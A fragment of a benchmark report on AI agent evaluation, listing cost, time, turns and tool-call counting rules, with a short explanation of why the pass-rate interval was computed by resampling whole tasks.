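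| Prices | $3.00, $0.30 and $15.00 per million, on 9 November 2026; no charge for cache writes |
| Cost per solved task | $3.00 ($2,232 ÷ 744 successful attempts) |
| Wall-clock time | Median 12 minutes, 95th percentile 41 minutes; excludes container start-up |
| Turns and tool calls | Averages of 44 turns and 57 calls per attempt, including 2 rejected calls |
| Rule for tool calls | Each request by the model for one action counts once, even if it fails; parallel calls count separately; automatic network retries don't count |
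| Records | Trajectories and results for every attempt published |

The interval for the pass rate comes from resampling tasks, keeping all three attempts at a task together. Treating the 1,200 attempts as independent would give a narrower interval of about 59% to 65% and overstate the precision, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.
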